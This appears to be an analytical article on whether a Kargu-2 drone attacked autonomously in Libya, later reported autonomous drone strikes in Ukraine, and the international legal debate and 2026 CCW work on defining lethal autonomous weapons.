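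Finally, the Panel may have taken the autonomy from STM's advertising and described it as something that happened in the fighting. The missing footnote and the infographic in annex 30 both fit this explanation. So does the phrase "fire, forget and find", if STM was already using "fire and forget" for a mode in which the drone selects targets. UNIDIR warned that a defence contractor's claims about artificial intelligence are often no more credible than a hostile state's denials, so a brochure would be a poor basis for the Panel's sentence. But the Panel wrote "were programmed", not "can be programmed", and said it had confidential military sources. The advertising also can't account for the whole passage, because Al-Monitor's sources confirmed that the drones were used in combat in Libya.

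These accounts overlap, since the Panel could have relied on a brochure and still have been right about what the drones did. The published evidence fits best, though not by a large margin, with a combination in which GNA forces or their Turkish advisers used Kargu-2s several times, operators normally approved the targets, and the Panel described a mode the drone was capable of as if it had been in use. The case for operator approval rests on denials by interested parties, and the Panel's notes or the logs from one control unit could overturn it.

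### The record since 2021

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya has not settled the matter in its later publications. Its correction to the 2021 report, issued on 18 May 2021, changed only a table row about letters to Italy. Aoun and colleagues had a better opportunity to settle the matter in May 2022, as the Panel had by then met representatives of Haftar's forces in Benghazi. Their report updated earlier investigations and revised the list of the types of weapon that states had sent to Libya illegally, but its summary neither repeats nor withdraws the claim about autonomous attacks. By the time of United Nations (2023), the Panel was dealing with other matters, such as weapons for the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan.

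As of December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that a Kargu-2 selected and attacked a target by itself in Libya. The Panel is not known to have withdrawn its sentence about the drone, and none of the six experts who signed the 2021 report is known to have publicly explained where the sentence came from.

Researchers have had to work from the same few sentences. Rešlová wrote in a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed". The case carries a warning that the facts in such texts may not always be proven. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists The New York Times article under a title containing the word "Allegedly".

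New Scientist, which had helped to start the story, published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026). The article was about a test that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry said had taken place two years earlier. The headline's "first time" suggests that the magazine's editors did not consider Libya an established case, though they had no new evidence from Libya.

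## How the case has been used in the debate on autonomous weapons

Despite the lack of proof, the Libya case has become part of the debate over whether states should restrict autonomous weapons. Campaigners cited it as a reason for a treaty, sceptics said it was nothing new, and researchers at the UN's disarmament institute thought the uncertainty was the most important thing about it.

### Arguments built on Libya

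Campaigners argue that soldiers crossed a line in Libya, so states need to agree on rules quickly. Their argument assumes that a weapon there attacked people whom nobody had selected, that such attacks are worse or more dangerous than ordinary drone strikes, and that a treaty would prevent some of them. In 2021, Stop Killer Robots treated the attack as established, although the first assumption has the least evidence of the three.

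UNIDIR made a more modest argument that is less vulnerable to this objection. It argued that somebody had used a drone with probably unreliable software in a real war, and that others would do the same whether or not the technology was ready. It expected the earliest users to be those willing to try very imperfect weapons with little concern for bystanders, rather than the rich and cautious states that lead in developing them. Turkish military sources confirmed that the drone was in combat, but the argument also depends on its operating mode. If operators approved every strike, mistakes by the recognition software would have done much less harm, and the case wouldn't show that anyone was prepared to rely on the software.

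Sceptics reply that an unproven attack can't justify a treaty. That is a good objection to citing Libya as proof, but the case for a treaty is older than the Kargu-2 and doesn't depend on what happened near Tripoli. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out much of it in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. He doubted that robots could tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering, and he feared that nobody would be responsible for the deaths they caused. He also asked whether it was wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it made fewer mistakes than people.

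Waiting for a proven case also has a cost, because armies could use such weapons for years before anyone proved it.

For UNIDIR, the main lesson of the case was this uncertainty about what had happened. It asked whether the world had crossed the threshold of autonomous weapons use and answered, "It's impossible to say. And that's exactly the point." A rule against autonomous target selection would regulate something that happens inside software. A government accused of breaking it could say that an operator had pressed the button, as Turkish officials did, and outsiders would struggle to disprove that.

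However, the law of war already has rules that depend on hidden facts, such as what a commander knew when ordering an attack, and investigators establish these from orders, records and witnesses. A treaty could require armies to keep mission logs, though the accused army would hold them. It could also limit things that are easier to observe. The ICRC has proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the use of autonomous weapons near civilians. But investigators would still have to show that a weapon was operating autonomously before applying those limits, unless states extended them to every weapon that can choose its own target.

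Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter who wrote the Lieber Institute's commentary, opposed a comprehensive ban on other grounds. He argued that international law already forbids the use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with it. He also thought that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefits. The ICRC answers that new rules are needed partly to clarify how the existing ones apply. Nasu's doubts about whether states would cooperate are harder to answer, and the events of 2026 partly support them.

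### Whether Libya was "first"

The Libya attack was almost certainly not the first by an autonomous weapon, though many people remember it that way. Axios had limited its claim to weapons that use machine learning. The Harpy was choosing radar transmitters as targets without operator approval decades earlier. The Panel also listed a Harpy in Libya, so the Kargu-2 may not have been the first autonomous weapon even in that war. In the article that Rešlová reprints, James Vincent noted that the Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather", and added that a definition broad enough to include the Harpy would also include land mines.

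Weapons that use a camera to recognise people may be more likely to mistake civilians for targets than weapons that seek radar. Kallenborn told Vincent that a radar-seeking weapon is unlikely to mistake a child walking down the street for a target, because the child doesn't carry a high-powered radar. Image recognition software might mistake the same child for a soldier.

People can also avoid a radar-seeking weapon such as the Harpy more easily than one that searches for people. A Pantsir crew can switch off its radar, and troops often do so because the signal gives them away. People can't switch off their human appearance, so if a Kargu-2 were searching for people, a fighter who had given up and was walking home would match its target category as well as one who was still shooting. The Harpy can still kill an operator sitting beside a radar, but the radar signal triggers the attack, and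 the operator has some control over that signal.

The ICRC proposes roughly the same legal boundary. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict others, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are "military objectives by nature". An air defence radar meets that test, but a pick-up truck doesn't, because it becomes a lawful target only through its use. Under these proposals a Harpy could still hunt radars, within limits, but a Kargu-2 couldn't search a road for people, or for "vehicles", which is too broad a category.

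Other claims of a first use have appeared since. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), drones that Ukrainian forces were testing near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, reportedly killed Russian soldiers around mid-2024 after someone switched them to "Terminator mode". The journal wrote that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That claim leaves out Libya, as does the headline in New Scientist. The magazine's source said the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, which would be a cruder search than the one the Panel seemed to describe, because the soldiers wouldn't even have specified a type of target.

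Libya is the earliest well-known case in which a weapon may have killed a person it picked out using machine learning, but the killing is unconfirmed. Nasu thought that arguing about the first death was misguided, and that it was more important to ask whether the drones could operate within the law of war and whether soldiers had used them lawfully.

### When the law protects a retreating fighter

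Retreating fighters are still lawful targets because they haven't surrendered and may regroup and fight again. Haftar's columns and the trucks carrying their ammunition were therefore lawful targets in principle, but a civilian car on the same road was not.

A fighter gains protection by becoming *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, when the enemy captures him, when he clearly shows that he wants to surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave him defenceless. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. So soldiers may shoot at a man running away with his rifle, but not at one who has stopped and raised his hands or one lying unconscious. The Panel described a force retreating "in disarray", which is likely to include people in all these conditions.

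A drone searching for people by itself would have to distinguish active fighters from those who are surrendering or incapacitated. In the Lieber Institute commentary, Nasu suggested that software could detect a fighter abandoning his weapon, especially if it was already looking for weapons. But a badly hurt man may be unable to let go of his rifle, and a camera may not show that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. STM's broad target categories don't cover these distinctions. If a fighter raises his hands when he sees the drone dive and no operator is watching, the software would have to recognise the gesture within seconds.

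To protect civilians, Nasu proposed using such drones only where commanders expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to keep them away. That would remove most of the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians, but it wouldn't protect people trying to surrender, because they are on the battlefield. Nasu acknowledged this, writing that using a system while knowing it can't spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, meaning to kill those who would otherwise be taken prisoner. International law clearly forbids such an order.

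One objection is that artillery is lawful even though a shell can't recognise a white flag either. Nasu asked why a drone that picks out legitimate targets should be less humane than long-range guns that hit everyone in an area. The comparison is fair on accuracy, but a gunner many kilometres away usually has no picture of the people under fire, whereas the Kargu-2 normally sends its operator one. An operator who sees raised hands on the screen has to break off the attack, so a soldier who chooses to attack without that picture gives up the information that would have obliged him to stop.

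The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If the link works, watching the screen is feasible, and it is hard to see how a soldier could justify not watching it. If the enemy is jamming the link, the comparison with artillery is stronger, though the attacker can still choose another weapon or wait.

Nasu and Heyns also disagreed about who would answer for an unlawful attack. Heyns worried that commanders might not understand the software well enough to be criminally liable for what it did. Nasu did not share this worry, arguing that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. Neither view can be tested against events in Libya, because nobody has publicly identified a commander who ordered a Kargu-2 attack there, lawful or not.

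### How writers have cited the case

Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook handles the uncertainty fairly well. She asks students whether the UN report is clear about the drone's mode and whether it contains any claim of casualties. But in another question she calls the Kargu-2 "the autonomous weapon system used", and in her introduction she begins with "might" but then states that the weapon targeted fleeing fighters.

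Other authors were also careful about what happened in Libya, but less so when describing the weapon. Nasu wrote that the Panel hadn't said for certain that autonomous drones killed anyone, but he described the Kargu-2 without qualification as able to select and attack human targets. *Deadly drones act alone*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, pointed out that the Panel didn't specify whether the drones had targeted, attacked or killed anyone. It then stated as fact that they use face recognition to find and strike targets "without explicit human direction". Readers who are told as fact that the drone hunts people by itself and that it was in Libya will probably assume that it hunted people there.

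UNIDIR was more cautious, concluding that the drones were "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". It pointed out that programming a drone for a mission is itself a form of human control. The AI Incident Database also acknowledged the uncertainty, but Stop Killer Robots did not.

UNIDIR wanted the states in the CCW, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, to study the incident before their review conference in December 2021. The ICRC addressed the treaty's expert group in August 2021, two months after the story broke. The passages of its statement that Rešlová reprints refer to "current military developments" but don't mention Libya. A disputed example would have weakened the ICRC's argument. By 2026 the UN human rights chief could cite a better-documented one.

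### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided it. People had set the petrol station as the destination, but Ukrainian investigators believe the drone then selected its own aim point, probably propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

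Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone or approving its target in flight. A wrecked Kargu-2 couldn't provide this kind of evidence, because a Kargu-2 has a radio however a soldier uses the drone.

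The drone's software suggests that it could select targets. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, and the experts said that the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The missing antenna and the presence of the computer are not enough to show target selection, because a drone that flies to a set of coordinates needs no antenna either, and the computer held images of the terrain that the drone could use to navigate.

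Even this falls a little short of proof. The account of the code came from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two drones with the same kind of computer, but the article doesn't show the one that killed the three civilians. Meduza's summary doesn't mention a log in which that drone identified a tank before it dived. The evidence makes it very likely that no operator was in contact with the drone and that its software could choose an aim point. It is reasonable to infer from the design and the place it struck that the software did so on 6 July.

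This is still far more than anyone has published about Libya. But the strike matches only some of what people feared in 2021. The software seems to have chosen a tank, not a person, and people had already decided to attack a petrol station. If that decision was unlawful, it was unlawful before the drone recognised anything. The attack in STM's 2018 film was similar in that respect, as the drone there also started from coordinates.

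As in 2021, some of the coverage presented autonomous killing as fact. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) had unqualified headlines. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) called the incident one of the first "confirmed" cases of AI-driven killing without real-time human oversight. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) made a narrower, better-supported claim, since it credits the finding to Ukraine and concerns only civilians and Russian drones.

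Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he was shocked by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three people, according to AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026). He supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, and added that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons in combat too. Türk did not present the Russian use as confirmed, and neither did Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), which referred to Russia's "reported use" of the drones.

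### Would the 2026 definition cover the Kargu-2?

Three days before Türk's speech, the CCW's expert group finished a text on these weapons. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the treaty's 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining the weapons and their use. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its report by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument might follow. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public on 6 September.

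The draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If the agreed text kept these words, the definition would exclude a drone that could only follow a truck chosen by its operator, because a person selects the target. It would also exclude a drone that could only fly to coordinates and explode, since it doesn't identify anything. It would cover the Harpy and any drone that searches a road and attacks the first vehicle it recognises.

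A single Kargu-2 might be able to do all of these things, which makes the definition hard to apply. Because the word "can" refers to what a weapon is able to do, a literal reading would make a Kargu-2 with a working area search a lethal autonomous weapon system even while an operator was choosing every target. The Panel's label would then be correct if the drones in Libya had that ability, whatever mode the soldiers used. But a state that owns such drones could argue that only the mode in use should count. In that case the definition wouldn't help to classify the attacks in Libya, because nobody knows which mode was in use.

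The literal reading would reduce UNIDIR's verification problem but not solve it. Inspectors could test a drone's abilities without reconstructing a flight over a battlefield, but the manufacturer could add an area-search function later in a software update or remove it before an inspection.

An attack that combines coordinates with recognition is harder to classify. If the target in Zaporizhzhia was the petrol station, people selected it and the drone only decided where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the drone selected it. The same question would arise if a soldier sent a Kargu-2 to a car park and let it pick a truck, although there would be a stronger case that the drone chose the target, because the trucks might belong to different people.

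The agreed definition doesn't prohibit anything by itself. Before the CCW's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Those 66 were just over half of the parties, and the CCW works by consensus. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported on 21 November that most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The conference extended the work to 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.
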